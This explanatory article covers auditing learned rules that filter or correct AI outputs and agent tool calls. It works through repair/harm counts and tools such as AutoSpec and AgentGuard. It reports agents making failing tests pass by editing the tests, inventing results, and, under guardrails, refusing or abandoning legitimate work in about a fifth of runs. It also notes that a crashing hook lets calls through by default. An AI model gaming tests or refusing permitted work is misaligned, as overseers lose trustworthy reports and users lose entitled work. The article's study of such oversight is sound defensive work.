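# Auditing learned rules that correct AI outputs before they are deployed

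## What a correction rule is and what its audit must establish

A correction rule is a short program that processes an AI model's outputs before they are used. It leaves most outputs unchanged and alters or withholds the rest. A bank might use one to stop certain transfers that an AI agent proposes, and a software company might use one to fix a mistake that a code-writing model keeps repeating. People can write these rules by hand, but increasingly a synthesis program generates them from a few outputs that someone has corrected. Such a rule can match all of those corrections and still wrongly alter or withhold outputs that were correct. Auditing a rule means finding out before release whether it makes such errors.

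### Trigger and action

The AI model whose outputs the rule corrects is the base model. Its weights, the numbers that training sets, stay unchanged. The rule consists of a trigger, which is the condition under which it acts, and an action, which is what it does then. If the base model f gives the output y = f(x) for an input x, a rule with trigger t and action a delivers

r(x) = a(x, y) if t(x, y) holds, and r(x) = y otherwise.

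A correction rule can replace an output, block it, or send it to a person. A rule that only blocks outputs is a filter.

For a classifier, a replacement can be as simple as adding a number to its score. *Rule Mining for Correcting Classification Models* (Suzuki, Iwashita and colleagues, 2023) covers models that score each case between −1 and 1, where the sign decides the class. Its rules pick out a group, such as everyone under 20, and shift that group's scores by a fixed amount, so that some predictions change sign. Replacements in generated code can be more complex. The language model GPT-3 often left out the "not" operator in data-handling code and so selected exactly the rows the user wanted to exclude. *Jigsaw* (Jain, Vaidyanath and colleagues, 2021) used users' corrections to learn a rewrite rule that puts the operator back.

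An AI agent acts through tool calls, which are requests to run a command, send a message or move money. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduces a small language for writing rules about these calls. In its bank example, when the agent is about to make a transfer, the rule checks whether the recipient is a verified family member and, if not, requires the user to confirm. The planned transfer and the failed check form the trigger, and the request for confirmation is the action. Other rules in the language stop the agent, run a predefined action, or send the language model back to plan a different step. The last option is hard to audit because nobody knows in advance what the new step will be.

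All three actions exist in at least one shipping product. Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent Claude Code describes hooks, which are user-written scripts that can run before a tool call and deny it, ask the user to approve it, or rewrite its input. Two details matter for any correction rule. By default, a hook that crashes or times out usually lets the call go ahead, so a filter with a mistyped file path blocks nothing unless the user turns on a stricter setting. Also, when an automatic check reviews calls, Claude Code can refuse a call that a hook has rewritten, because the check's approval of the original wording doesn't extend to the replacement.

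### Why people use rules instead of retraining

Many organisations that use a large model can't retrain it on the corrected outputs instead of using a correction rule, because they can only send it inputs and receive outputs and have no access to its weights. Jain and colleagues designed their system to work within this restriction. They also wanted to plug in each newer model as it appeared.

Rules also run quickly. Wang and colleagues report that theirs add milliseconds of delay. The more computationally intensive program search in *Jigsaw* took under 3 seconds, after about 7 seconds of waiting for Codex, the code model it uses.

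Correction rules also give developers control over which predictions change. Retraining can change any prediction, but a rule changes only those for which its trigger condition holds. Suzuki and colleagues had in mind developers who want this control because their model feeds other software.

People can also read a rule. *AUTOSPEC* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives one that blocks a destructive file operation unless it targets a temporary file. A reviewer can read that rule and disagree with it, which is impossible with a few billion model weights. But the text of a rule doesn't always define its terms. One rule in *AgentSpec* keeps a household robot from pouring water onto a laptop by checking whether the object underneath is "wettable". That word is defined by a separate list of permitted objects, such as houseplants, so a reviewer needs the list as well to understand the rule.

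### A rule that swaps day and month

Suppose a model that extracts delivery dates from suppliers' documents sometimes confuses day and month. For example, an American supplier writes 03/04/2026, meaning 4 March, and the model returns 3 April. Reviewers correct a few of these errors, and a synthesis program uses the corrections to produce a rule that swaps day and month whenever the sender is American.

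Each correction is an example that pairs an input and the model's output with the corrected output. In other settings, the input and output have only a verdict of acceptable or unacceptable. The target is the ideal behaviour, which here means giving the date that each supplier meant. No one has a program that does this, so the reviewers can only sample the target by collecting examples or asking someone about a particular document.

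The rule can easily change outputs that don't contain the error it targets. When a supplier in Ohio writes "March 4", the date is unambiguous, so the model correctly returns 4 March, but the rule changes it to 3 April. This is a harm, which is a right output that the rule makes wrong or blocks. A repair is a wrong output that the rule makes right.

An auditor must count repairs and harms on held-out outputs, which are labelled outputs that were not used to synthesise the rule or to select it from other candidates. The synthesis program chose the rule because it agreed with its own examples, so those examples can't show how often the rule repairs or harms other outputs. Ma and colleagues let a stripped-down version of their method edit hand-written safety rules, keeping an edit only if it raised the score on the method's working data. On held-out data, the edited rules scored 0.480, where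 1 is perfect, compared with 0.698 for the original rules. (The full method reached 0.980.) If a reviewer tries ten candidate rules on the same held-out outputs and keeps the best one, those outputs no longer count as held-out for that rule.

Suppose the reviewers label 2,000 held-out dates, of which the model got 1,700 right. The rule fires on 120 of the 2,000, a firing rate of 6%. It corrects 84 wrong dates and makes 24 right dates wrong. Another 6 were wrong and stay wrong, for example because the model picked up an order date, which swapping day and month does not fix. The last 6 were right and stay right because day and month are equal, as in 5 May. Adding the 1,880 dates on which the rule does nothing gives the four-way table of outcomes.

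| | Right after the rule | Wrong after the rule | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 1,676 | 24 (harms) | 1,700 |
| Wrong before | 84 (repairs) | 216 | 300 |
| Total | 1,760 | 240 | 2,000 |

### Why accuracy hides harm

Accuracy rises from 85% to 88%, which sounds like a good reason to release the rule. But accuracy comes from the bottom row of the table, and the bottom row contains only the difference between repairs and harms:

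change in accuracy = (repairs − harms) / outputs = (84 − 24) / 2,000 = 3 percentage points.

Any rule that repairs 60 more dates than it harms gives the same 88%. It could repair 60 errors and harm nothing, or repair all 300 errors and make 240 correct dates wrong.

One in five firings of the date rule does harm. Whether that is tolerable depends on how serious the errors are. The rule makes 3.5 repairs for each harm, so it is worse than no rule if a new error is more than 3.5 times as serious as an old one. This is plausible, because staff who know that the model makes mistakes with American dates may have been checking them, and may stop once a rule is in place.

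The table also shows that the trigger cannot distinguish misread American dates from correctly read ones. The rule fired on 30 correct dates and made 24 of them wrong. The other 6 stayed correct only because their day and month were the same number, so swapping them changed nothing. The rule still improves accuracy overall because the base model happened to be wrong on 90 of the 120 dates.

Other actions on the same trigger would change the counts in the table. A filter would hold back all 120 dates, which counts as 30 harms and no repairs, though it would also keep 90 wrong dates out of circulation. Sending the 120 to a person would repair 90 and harm none, provided the person reads every document correctly, but it would require 120 readings, some of them wasted on dates that were already right. Wang and colleagues ran a code-writing agent on deliberately risky instructions and inspected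 the programs that their hand-written rules stopped. They counted 58 of the 333 as harmless. Because every instruction asked for something risky, that share could be higher or lower in ordinary work.

The four-way split is older than learned correction rules. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) used it to compare a new version of a classifier with the one it replaces, and called a case a negative flip if the old version got it right and the new one gets it wrong. Its negative flip rate divides these cases by all cases, which for the date rule gives 24 / 2,000, or 1.2%. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) applies the same measure to a filter that lets an otherwise unchanged model decline to answer, and sets the threshold for declining by how many right answers this loses on held-out data. Suzuki and colleagues divide by the changed predictions instead, so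 their "confidence" is repairs / (repairs + harms), here 84 / 108, or 78%.

A rule's harm rate depends on the denominator, so a reviewer should ask for the counts. The same 24 harms are 1.2% of all outputs, 1.4% of the outputs that were right before correction, 20% of firings, and 22% of the dates that went from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

Some published work counts both the failures that checks repair and the correct results they harm. *Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 580 scenarios with tools for tasks such as email, calendars and finance. Three checks came before every tool call, and each could pass the call, return it to the agent with feedback, or, after repeated failures, block it and alert a person. Without the checks, one agent, built on Claude Opus 4.5, got 429 runs right and 151 wrong. With them, 30 of the wrong runs became right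 and 2 of the right runs became wrong. That is 15 repairs for each harm, a far better ratio than the date rule's. The checks were designed by hand, however, so the result is not evidence about learned rules. A single model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, also wrote the scenarios, ran the checks and judged the outcomes, though its judgements matched human ones in 56 of 60 sampled cases.

An audit that counts harms can still miss some if its scoring is coarse. *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (2026) has a larger model step in at a few points of a smaller model's reasoning. It counts the problems that flip from wrong to right and from right to wrong, because a better average can hide problems that got worse. But it scores a problem as right if any of eight attempts succeeds, so the count would miss a drop from eight successes to one.

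Measuring only a rule's harm is no safer than measuring only its accuracy, since a rule that never fires does no harm. *When Lower Harm Misleads* (2026) makes the same point about models that let a person correct the concepts behind their predictions. A model that barely responds to corrections does little harm but loses most of their benefit. A model that starts from worse predictions also shows less harm, because it has fewer correct predictions to lose. An audit of correction rules should therefore report repairs and harms together, and compare two rules only on the same outputs of the same base model.

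### The questions in the order a reviewer meets them

A reviewer first considers whether a rule can correct these errors at all, and only later turns to the four-way table. Some errors have no feature that a trigger could detect. For example, none of Suzuki and colleagues' rules helps misclassified people between 20 and 30, because the scores of the two classes overlap too much. Even when a trigger finds the errors, the right answer may still be unknown, which is one reason why *Rule-Based Error Detection and Correction to Operationalize Movement Trajectory Classification* (2023) learns rules that flag a prediction separately from rules that assign a new class.

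Even if a rule can help, the audit must establish whether it is the intended rule. "Swap for American senders" fits the reviewers' corrections, but "Swap for American senders who write dates with slashes" may fit them all too, and it would not have applied to the supplier in Ohio. If every corrected document used slashes, we cannot tell from the corrections which rule was intended.

The audit must next establish what, if anything, has been proved about the rule. A proof needs a specification, which is a written, checkable statement of the conditions outputs must satisfy, such as that every output is a date that exists. Such a proof is useful, but it doesn't show that the date is the one the supplier meant.

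The reviewer has to use the table to estimate whatever no proof covers. The 24 harms occurred in one sample of 2,000, but the decision concerns the documents that will arrive next month. So the reviewer needs to know how much higher the true rate of harm could plausibly be than the rate in the sample.

Even a good estimate holds only for documents like those in the sample. If an American company opens an office in Germany and starts writing dates with the day first, a sample without such letters won't show how the rule handles them. Auditors have to look for these cases deliberately.

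The last question is what happens when a model changes. Ma and colleagues argue that safety rules that fit an agent well at deployment fit it less well as its models, tools and prompts change. If the vendor releases a version of the base model that reads American dates correctly, the date rule will ruin nearly every date on which it fires, even though the rule itself hasn't changed. The rule may also contain its own language model to decide whether a sender is American, and an update to that model would change when the rule fires.

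## Synthesising rules from examples

The designers of a synthesis program choose the language in which rules are written, the search that produces candidate rules, and the score that selects one of them. A reviewer who knows these choices can tell which alternatives the search covered and which data can still be used to test the selected rule.

### The language, the search and the score

The language fixes which conditions and actions a rule can contain. If a trigger in the date rule's language can test the sender's country but not the date's format, no number of corrections can produce the rule "swap for American senders who write dates with slashes". The program will return the broader rule, "swap for American senders", with no sign that a narrower one would have been better. A small language also helps the audit, because a program can sometimes work through every rule in it, which is impossible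 for rules in Python.

The type of search affects what a reviewer can conclude from the result. If an exhaustive search returns nothing, no rule in the language fits the examples. An exhaustive search can also list all consistent rules, those that agree with every example seen so far. A reviewer can then look for a distinguishing input, on which two of these rules give different results. A heuristic search tries only some candidates, so a suitable rule may still exist if it fails. If it succeeds, the reviewer gets one rule without a list of the other consistent ones.

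The simplest score checks whether a rule agrees with every example. When some labels are wrong, or no rule in the language fits every example, the program needs a score that tolerates errors. The choice of score then determines how many new errors are acceptable for each error the rule fixes. Outputs used for scoring are no longer held-out, so for every method a reviewer needs to check which data were used to select the rule and whether anyone tested it on other data.

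### Narrowing a set of replacement rules

*NoFAQ* (D'Antoni, Singh and Vaughn, 2016) presents a tool that corrects faulty terminal commands. The commands come from people rather than an AI model, but the rules have the same two parts as any correction rule. The trigger matches the command and the error message it caused, and the action replaces the command with a new one. Each example therefore consists of a faulty command, its error message and the corrected command.

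Suppose a beginner types `java Run.java` and gets an error that Java could not find or load the main class Run.java. The right command would have been `java Run`. From this single example, NoFAQ builds a rule made entirely of fixed words. The rule fires only on that exact command and error message, and always returns `java Run`.

NoFAQ then receives a second example, which corrects `java Meta.java` to `java Meta`. It compares the example with the rule word by word, keeping the words that match and replacing each word that differs with a variable. The variable must begin and end with whatever letters the examples share at that position. `Run.java` and `Meta.java` share no opening letters but both end in ".java", so the trigger now accepts any word with that ending.

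The rule can't hard-code the corrected word either, since it was Run in one example and Meta in the other. NoFAQ lists the ways its language can extract the right word from the input and discards those that fail on either example. D'Antoni and colleagues show three that work on both. The last column of this table adds an input that neither example covers.

| How the rule produces the corrected word | Run.java | Meta.java | com.acme.Run.java |
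|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the last five characters | Run | Meta | com.acme.Run |
| Keep everything before the first dot | Run | Meta | com |
| Keep everything before the last dot | Run | Meta | com.acme.Run |

Java programs that belong to a package have dots in their full names, so com.acme.Run.java is a plausible mistake. It is a distinguishing input because keeping everything before the first dot gives `java com`, which is wrong. The choice between the other two doesn't matter because the trigger only accepts words that end in ".java", where the last dot is always five characters from the end.

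NoFAQ can store a very large number of rules this way. If three words of the output each have 48 possible expressions, a list of 144 expressions represents 48³ (110,592) rules. D'Antoni and colleagues show that one word can still have as many as 48 possible expressions when the examples are too uniform, using an artificial pair in which aaaa must become aa and bbbb must become bb. The algorithm returns only one rule from the set, so a reviewer should ask for the whole set, which the program already stores.

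Even the whole set leaves out some consistent rules. To save work, NoFAQ omits rules that have a variable where a fixed word still fits, and adds them only when a new example requires it. If both examples of a file-moving mistake involve .jpg files, the trigger will match only .jpg files, and the set won't contain the rule for all files, which is also consistent with the examples. Narrow triggers limit harm because the rule doesn't change commands unlike its examples, but they also miss some commands the rule could have fixed.

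NoFAQ selects rules solely by whether they reproduce all the examples. D'Antoni and colleagues proved that the order of the examples makes no difference, so a reviewer who reruns the synthesis on the same examples gets the same set of rules. They collected 92 problems, 76 from an existing tool with hand-written rules and 16 from help forums. NoFAQ learned rules for 81 of them from two to five examples each, but this result doesn't measure the share of new commands that those rules would fix.

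### Learning code rewrites from users' corrections

Jigsaw, which Jain and colleagues built around GPT-3 and Codex, applies its rules to code written by those models. The user describes a task on a table of data in words and can add tests, each a small input table with its expected output. Jigsaw runs the model's suggestions on these tests and shows the user any that pass, without changing them. At least one suggestion passed for 30% to 60% of tasks, depending on the model and dataset. If none pass, Jigsaw tries to transform the failed code until it does.

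Some of Jigsaw's transformations are built in. For instance, it swaps variable names because the model may write `df1.merge(df2)` where the user needed `df2.merge(df1)`. It learns others from users' manual corrections to incorrect code. Jigsaw compares the code before and after each edit as syntax trees, which represent a program as nested calls, names and values. It groups similar edits, and a synthesis framework called Prose searches for one tree rewrite that covers each group. Jain and colleagues grouped the edits because they wanted a few general rewrites rather than one for every edit.

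One example asks for the fourth value in column C. The model wrote `dfin.ix[3, 'C']`, and the corrected code is `dfin.loc[3, 'C']`. A rule that replaces `.ix` with `.loc` makes this correction, but `.loc` looks up a row by its label. In a new table the labels start at 0, so label 3 belongs to the fourth row. If the user has sorted the table, the row labelled 3 can be anywhere, so the same code can return the wrong value. A test reveals this only if its table has labels out of order.

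Jigsaw uses the user's tests to help decide when to apply a learned rewrite and to check the result. It leaves code that passes the tests unchanged, so a rewrite can't damage it. Code that fails must pass after the rewrite before Jigsaw treats it as correct. This gives a reviewer a fresh check on every task, which is more than most correction rules offer. But the protection depends on the quality of the user's tests, and a task without tests has no protection.

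Jigsaw learns rewrites from users' edits and uses each task's tests to choose which one to apply. Jain and colleagues ran a hackathon with 25 users in two sessions and updated Jigsaw after the first. In the second, users solved about 10% more tasks. These tasks were new data, but the update also changed the examples that Jigsaw puts in the model's prompt, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the learned rewrites.

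Both tools are now obsolete, and coding agents do much of what they did. *AGENTGUARD* (Dai and Wang, 2026) describes agents that run commands, see the results and decide whether to retry or change their approach. For developers who still want fixed rules, newer methods either edit rules that an expert has written or use a language model to write the rules.

### Editing a filter until its score stops rising

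AutoSpec, by Ma and colleagues, edits an expert's rules for AI agents. It learns from traces, records of everything an agent did in one session. A person labels each trace as safe or unsafe. The rules combine predicates, which are yes-or-no tests such as whether a command deletes files. Each kind of agent has a library of 16 to 24 predicates.

The method combines two older techniques. In counterexample-guided synthesis, a synthesiser proposes a rule and a verifier checks it against a specification on all inputs. If the rule fails, the verifier returns a counterexample, an input for which the rule gives a wrong result. The synthesiser adds this input to its constraints and tries again. When the verifier finds no counterexample, the rule meets the specification on every input.

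AutoSpec has no specification that covers every input, so its verifier can only compare a rule's verdicts with the labels on the traces people have collected. Verification is therefore weaker here than in the original technique. When AutoSpec stops, it has established only how well the rule fits those traces.

Inductive logic programming learns logical rules from examples and background facts. Given background facts B, positive examples E⁺ and negative examples E⁻, it searches for a hypothesis H such that

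B and H together imply every example in E⁺ and no example in E⁻.

In AutoSpec, the background facts record which predicates hold at each event of a trace. The positive examples are unsafe traces that the current rule missed, and the negative examples are safe traces that it flagged. The solver searches for the smallest combination of predicates that separates the two groups.

Ma and colleagues explain the loop with a rule that blocks every network call, which they run on 10 unsafe and 15 safe traces. AutoSpec first collects the rule's mistakes, nine of which are false alarms about package managers (programs that download software). The logic solver then finds that one predicate, "is a package manager", picks out these nine traces.

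AutoSpec then turns the predicate into candidate edits. It can add a condition or an exception to narrow a rule, or drop a condition or add an alternative rule to catch more cases. Here it adds an exception for package managers. It scores every candidate on the labelled traces and keeps the best one if it raises the score. After this edit, precision (the share of alarms that are correct) reaches 0.75.

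The next round deals with a script that the rule missed because it sends credentials to an outside server by a route the network predicate doesn't detect. The solver proposes two predicates, "reads credentials" and "contacts an external host", and AutoSpec adds their combination as an alternative rule. The loop ends when the score reaches a target, when no candidate improves it, or after a fixed number of rounds.

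The score is F1, which combines precision P with recall R, the share of unsafe traces that the rules catch:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R) = caught / (caught + (false alarms + misses) / 2).

AutoSpec breaks ties by higher precision, then by fewer unresolved mistakes and finally by fewer rules. The formula gives a false alarm and a miss the same weight, and a reviewer may disagree with that choice. For an agent that can erase a company's files, a miss is probably much worse than a false alarm.

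The score has another weakness, because people label whole traces while rules fire on single events. A rule gets credit for an unsafe trace if it fires on any event in that trace. It could block a harmless step, let the dangerous one through, and still score perfectly. The code traces average only 1.4 events, so there are few chances for this error, but the household robot traces average 5.1. For those, a reviewer should check which events the rule fired on.

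Ma and colleagues used 291 traces, 191 from agents that run code and 100 from simulated household robots. They report that F1 rose from 0.698 to 0.980 for code, as mentioned earlier, and from 0.493 to 0.933 for robots. For code, false alarms fell from 31 to 2. For robots, the edited filter cut misses from 35 to 3 but did new harm by raising 4 false alarms, where the expert's version had raised none.

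AutoSpec selects a rule by its score on the same traces from which it mines counterexamples. For the robots it tried 600 candidates on at most 100 traces, so a good score could partly reflect luck. Ma and colleagues say their scores of 0.980 and 0.933 come from separate traces, but their counts cast doubt on this. In the robot results, AutoSpec caught 49 unsafe traces and missed 3, which adds up to all 52 unsafe traces in the robot dataset. For code, the figures for the expert's rules imply 38 unsafe test traces and those for AutoSpec imply 48, so the two can't come from the same test set. Both scores are also identical to those AutoSpec reached on the traces it learned from.

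Ma and colleagues provide better evidence in a different experiment, where they split the traces at random, learned rules from 70% of them and tested the rules on the other 30%. F1 was 0.957 for code and 0.842 for robots, and one in five of the robot alarms was false. Even the code result may overstate the method's accuracy, because GPT-5.1-Codex wrote the safe code traces from prompts designed to avoid triggering the security predicates, and ordinary work isn't designed that way.

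Although the scores are uncertain, the rules are easy to inspect. AutoSpec is deterministic, so a reviewer can rerun it and reproduce its output. The remaining mistakes also show where the library lacks a useful predicate.

### Why the smallest revision is hard to find

AutoSpec can stop at a rule that no single edit improves, even when a better rule is several edits away. When Ma and colleagues allowed only one edit per round, F1 on the code traces reached just 0.72. A reviewer would like the smallest revision that fixes the known mistakes, since it leaves most of a trusted rule intact and is quick to read.

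Finding it is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast on all large cases. Li, Gilad and colleagues (2025) proved the NP-hardness in *Refining Labeling Functions with Limited Labeled Data* for labelling functions, which are short rules that label training data. The proof requires only that a rule consist of yes-or-no conditions, so it also applies to correction rules.

Imagine a filter that lets six harmful commands through, numbered 1 to 6. It also lets one harmless command through, and must continue to do so. We can extend its trigger with three conditions, none of which holds for the harmless command:

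- A holds for commands 2, 3, 5 and 6.
- B holds for commands 1, 2 and 3.
- C holds for commands 4, 5 and 6.

The harmless command fails every condition we add, and the filter lets it through. A harmful command that also failed every added condition would take the same path through the rule, so the filter would let it through too. Each of the six harmful commands must therefore satisfy at least one added condition, and the smallest revision is the smallest set of conditions that achieves this.

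This is the set cover problem, which asks for the fewest sets that together contain every item on a list. We can turn any set cover problem into a rule revision problem by making one harmful command for each item and one condition for each set. A fast method for finding the smallest revision would therefore also solve set cover quickly, and set cover is NP-hard. Li and colleagues used another reduction from set cover to show that revising a whole set of rules while changing the fewest outputs is also NP-hard.

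Practical systems use heuristics, which don't guarantee the smallest revision. A greedy method picks the condition that covers the most remaining cases, so here it starts with A. It then needs both B and C to cover commands 1 and 4, so it ends up with three conditions when B and C alone would have been enough. AutoSpec uses this kind of greedy set cover to choose among the solver's suggestions.

Li and colleagues' main heuristic revises a rule by repeatedly adding the condition that best separates examples with different labels. They proved that the revised rule fits every labelled example, as long as the language has a condition to tell each pair of examples apart. In the cases they could compare, the heuristic's rules were only slightly larger than the smallest possible ones. An exhaustive search already exceeded their ten-minute limit with ten examples.

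A rule guaranteed to fit its examples also fits those with wrong labels, and it can become long. After 40 examples from a news dataset, the average revised rule had about 13 conditions, or one for every three examples. Li and colleagues take the fact that rules grow more slowly than the number of examples as a sign that they aren't overfitting. But at one condition per three examples, many conditions could still match chance patterns in the sample.

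A simple greedy method can produce a longer rule than the examples require. In one product-review example, two reviews mention four and five stars, both call the product great, and both should count as positive. A third gives one star, calls the product bad and should stay negative. The greedy method can add one condition for the word "four" and another for "five", when "great" alone would do. The shorter rule is easier to read but may not be the intended one, since it would also count "not great" as positive.

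In the main experiments, each revision was selected using between a few and 150 labelled examples. Li and colleagues then measured accuracy on the full datasets, which consisted mostly of examples not used for selection, and it improved on eight of nine. However, they measured the accuracy of labels that a separate model produced by combining the outputs of many rules, so an individual rule could have become worse without the result showing it.

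### Rules written by language models

A language model can write a rule in any notation, including plain English. There is then no fixed list of candidate rules to search, so a reviewer can't ask for every rule that fits the examples or conclude anything from a failure to find one. The reviewer has to rely on the rule's score and on tests on other data.

*RuleChef* (Kovács, Verdha and Recski, 2026) uses a language model to write text patterns that find names, dates, case numbers and other personal information in court decisions. One such pattern is a one- or two-digit number followed by the name of a month. The patterns work on their own rather than correcting another model's output, but the same procedure would work for writing a correction rule's trigger.

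The language model first writes a set of rules from a description of the task and some examples. A program runs the rules and groups their failures into missed passages, wrongly marked passages and passages given the wrong type. The language model receives a sample from each group, along with the current rules and their scores, and writes a patch that can add, change or delete rules. The sampled failures come only from the training data. The program then scores the patched rules on a separate development split and keeps the patch if F1 doesn't fall or if precision rises.

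Kovács and colleagues compared versions of the method on 600 test passages that were not used to write or accept the rules. These are the versions' F1 scores out of 100.

| Version | Dates, codes and quantities | Names and other types | Number of rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| One round of writing, no patches | 74.2 | 7.4 | 31 |
| Patches without the acceptance check | 63.2 | 38.2 | 38 |
| Patches that pass the acceptance check | 83.5 | 44.4 | 36 |

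Patches without the check made the rules for dates, codes and quantities worse, because the language model wrote patterns that fitted the failures it had seen. Adding the check more than reversed that loss. Each row comes from a single run, but the 20-point gap is much larger than the difference of about 3 points between repeated runs. Rerunning the synthesis may produce different rules, so a reviewer must test the exact rules that the developer plans to release.

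Kovács and colleagues use the development split to decide which patches to keep, so it helps select the rules even though they call it held-out. The split can also contain too few cases to judge a particular rule. A rule for quantities had 100% precision on the development split, where it matched only two passages. On the test passages, F1 for quantities was only 5.7, because the rule also matched case numbers such as 1432/03.

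When two rules conflict, RuleChef uses a lower confidence bound to reduce the estimated precision of rules with few matches. At the usual 95% level, the bound is 0.34 for two correct matches out of two and 0.89 for 95 out of 100. This stops the quantity rule from overriding a well-tested rule, but doesn't remove the quantity rule. A person who read the rule saw the problem and wrote one sentence telling the language model that such numbers are case numbers. After the next patch, F1 for quantities was 35.6.

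AgentGuard's language is closer to ordinary instructions. Dai and Wang started from 642 recorded failures of coding agents on 382 tasks. They set aside 100 tasks before deriving any rules and used 461 failures from the other 282. They turned each failure into a finding that records the situation, the agent's action, the outcome, the supporting evidence and the stage of work.

In one finding, an agent made a failing test pass by changing the test instead of fixing the bug. The resulting guardrail specifies when it applies, what the agent must not do, when an exception holds and what to do instead. In this case, the agent must not change the test unless the task is to correct it, and must fix the program instead. AgentGuard merges duplicate rules, absorbs a specific rule into a general one if this restricts no additional legitimate work, and keeps rules separate if they call for different responses.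 AgentGuard reduced 461 findings to 15 guardrails in this way.

These 15 were selected using four written criteria rather than a numerical score: evidence in a trace, a trigger that the agent can observe before it acts, a clear alternative, and no interference with legitimate work. The collection contained only failures, so Dai and Wang could not check the last criterion against successful runs before the final test.

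For that test, Claude Code with the model Claude Haiku 4.5 attempted each of the 100 separate tasks three times with the guardrails and three times without. The share of runs with abnormal behaviour, such as unsafe commands or invented results, fell from 69.0% to 26.7% with the guardrails, and the share of fully successful runs rose from 21.7% to 35.0%. But the agent refused or abandoned legitimate work in 58 of the 300 guarded runs (19.3%) and in none of the unguarded runs. Three reviewers judged each guarded run and found that the guardrails prevented abnormal behaviour in 129 runs, stopped legitimate work in 55 and introduced new abnormal behaviour in 7, with some runs counted in more than one group.

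The separation by task makes this a stronger test than a score on the original failures, but it has limits. The reviewers could see which runs had guardrails, because the instructions appear in the traces. The guardrails are also only instructions in the prompt, so the agent has to apply them and no program blocks an action. Every task also contained a planted problem, such as an unsafe request or a missing file. Most ordinary tasks don't, so the guardrails would have less abnormal behaviour to prevent there, but they can still make the agent refuse legitimate work.

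## Whether the model's errors can be corrected by a rule

A rule's trigger can only test the input, the base model's output and any other data that a developer connects to it. If the wrong outputs look the same as the right ones in all of this data, a trigger that fires on the wrong ones will also fire on right ones. A reviewer therefore has to find out first whether anything in the data distinguishes the errors, and whether it also indicates the right answer.

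### Withdrawing a label and replacing it

Shakarian, Simari and Bastian (2025), in *Probabilistic Foundations for Metacognition via Hybrid-AI*, work out the theory for classifiers. They study error detecting and correcting rules, which a program learns from labelled data without needing the model's weights. An error detecting rule withdraws a label:

if the model predicts α and any of the conditions c₁, …, cₖ holds, the prediction is an error.

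The case is then left without that label, so this rule is a filter. An error correcting rule assigns a new label:

if the model predicts α and condition c holds, the label becomes β.

In one example, a model labels each car with a make and a country of origin. If it returns both "Toyota" and "US", the labels contradict each other, and a detecting rule withdraws "Toyota". A correcting rule might replace it with "Dodge".

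People write the list of possible conditions, and the program chooses among them. Conditions can come from knowledge of the field, from the model's other outputs, as in the car example, or from other models. *Rule-Based Error Detection and Correction to Operationalize Movement Trajectory Classification* classifies GPS tracks as walking, cycling, bus, car or train, and uses two kinds of condition. One checks whether the speed exceeds a maximum taken from the training data, and the other uses the output of a separate yes-or-no classifier for each means of transport.

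The program builds the detecting rules by adding one condition at a time, each time choosing the one that catches the most additional errors. It stops when any further condition would withdraw too many correct labels. The correcting rules come second and relabel only cases that a detecting rule has flagged.

### When withdrawing a label helps

The precision of a label is the share of its predictions that are right, and its recall is the share of cases deserving the label that receive it. Let p be the precision of label α, s the share of α predictions on which the condition holds, and e the share of those that are wrong. The rule withdraws a share s of the predictions, including s(1 − e) that were right, which leaves

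new precision = (p − s(1 − e)) / (1 − s).

Subtracting p gives the identity that Shakarian and colleagues prove:

change in precision = s / (1 − s) × (e − (1 − p)).

The first factor is positive whenever the condition holds for some but not all α predictions, so precision rises if and only if e is greater than 1 − p. That is, the model's error rate when the condition holds must exceed its ordinary error rate for that label. The proof does not require the conditions to be independent of the errors or of each other.

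Suppose a model predicts α 1,000 times with a precision of 85%, so 850 predictions are right and 150 are wrong. The condition holds for 100 of the 1,000 predictions, and 60 of those 100 are wrong. Withdrawing them leaves 900 predictions, of which 810 are right, so precision rises to 90%. The identity gives the same increase: 0.1 / 0.9 × (0.60 − 0.15) = 0.05.

The cost is the 40 right labels that the rule withdraws, which count as harms. They are 40 of 850, so the model loses 4.7% of its recall. If its recall was 85%, it is now 81%. In general, with R for the original recall,

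loss of recall = s(1 − e) × R / p.

Withdrawing labels can never raise recall, so every error detecting rule trades some recall for precision unless all the labels it withdraws are wrong.

A trigger can pass this test and still be poor. If only 16 of the 100 predictions had been wrong, precision would still have risen by about a tenth of a percentage point, but the rule would have withdrawn 84 correct labels to remove 16 wrong ones. The test is easier to pass when the model is accurate. At 99% precision, a condition with a 2% error rate is enough. The comparison also has to be made separately for each label, because an error rate of 30% that is high for one label may be normal for another.

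### When no replacement is good enough

In the example, 60 of the 100 predictions under the trigger are wrong. Suppose the right labels for the 100 are α in 40 cases, β in 35 and γ in 25. The trigger is good at finding errors, but α is still the most common right label. Relabelling all 100 as β would correct 35 errors and introduce 40 new ones.

Shakarian and colleagues expect this pattern in well-trained models. Such a model picks the most probable label given what it can distinguish, so the next most probable label is usually a worse choice. Unless another condition separates the β cases from the γ cases, a rule can show that the prediction is doubtful without supplying a better one.

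By the theorem on relabelling, changing predictions to a new label β lowers the precision of β if β is right for a smaller share of the relabelled cases than of the model's own β predictions. Suppose the model predicts β 500 times and is right 425 times, or 85%. If a rule relabels another 100 cases as β and 35 of those labels are right, then 460 of the 600 β labels are right, or 77%.

This test can give a different result from comparing repairs with harms. If the right labels had been α in 30 cases, β in 50 and γ in 20, relabelling would repair 50 and harm 30, so the model would get more cases right overall. But the precision of β would fall to 79%. The learning program for GPS tracks would reject this replacement because it drops any that is no more precise than the label it assigns, though a reviewer who cares about total errors might accept it.

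With only two labels, if a prediction of "no" is wrong, the correct answer is "yes". So if more than half of the predictions under a trigger are wrong, switching them all to the other label fixes more errors than it introduces.

### Experiments on tracks, prices and images

The GPS experiments show how much success at detecting errors can differ from success at correcting them. The experiments used three neural networks, and the program learned its rules from the networks' training data.

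| Base model | F1 for detecting errors | Accuracy without rules | Accuracy with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 0.984 | 0.755 | 0.755 |
| LRCN with attention | 0.969 | 0.751 | 0.763 |
| LRCN | 0.875 | 0.747 | 0.760 |

Correction did not improve the model whose errors were easiest to detect, although about a quarter of its predictions were wrong. For that model, the rules are useful for withholding labels or sending them to a person.

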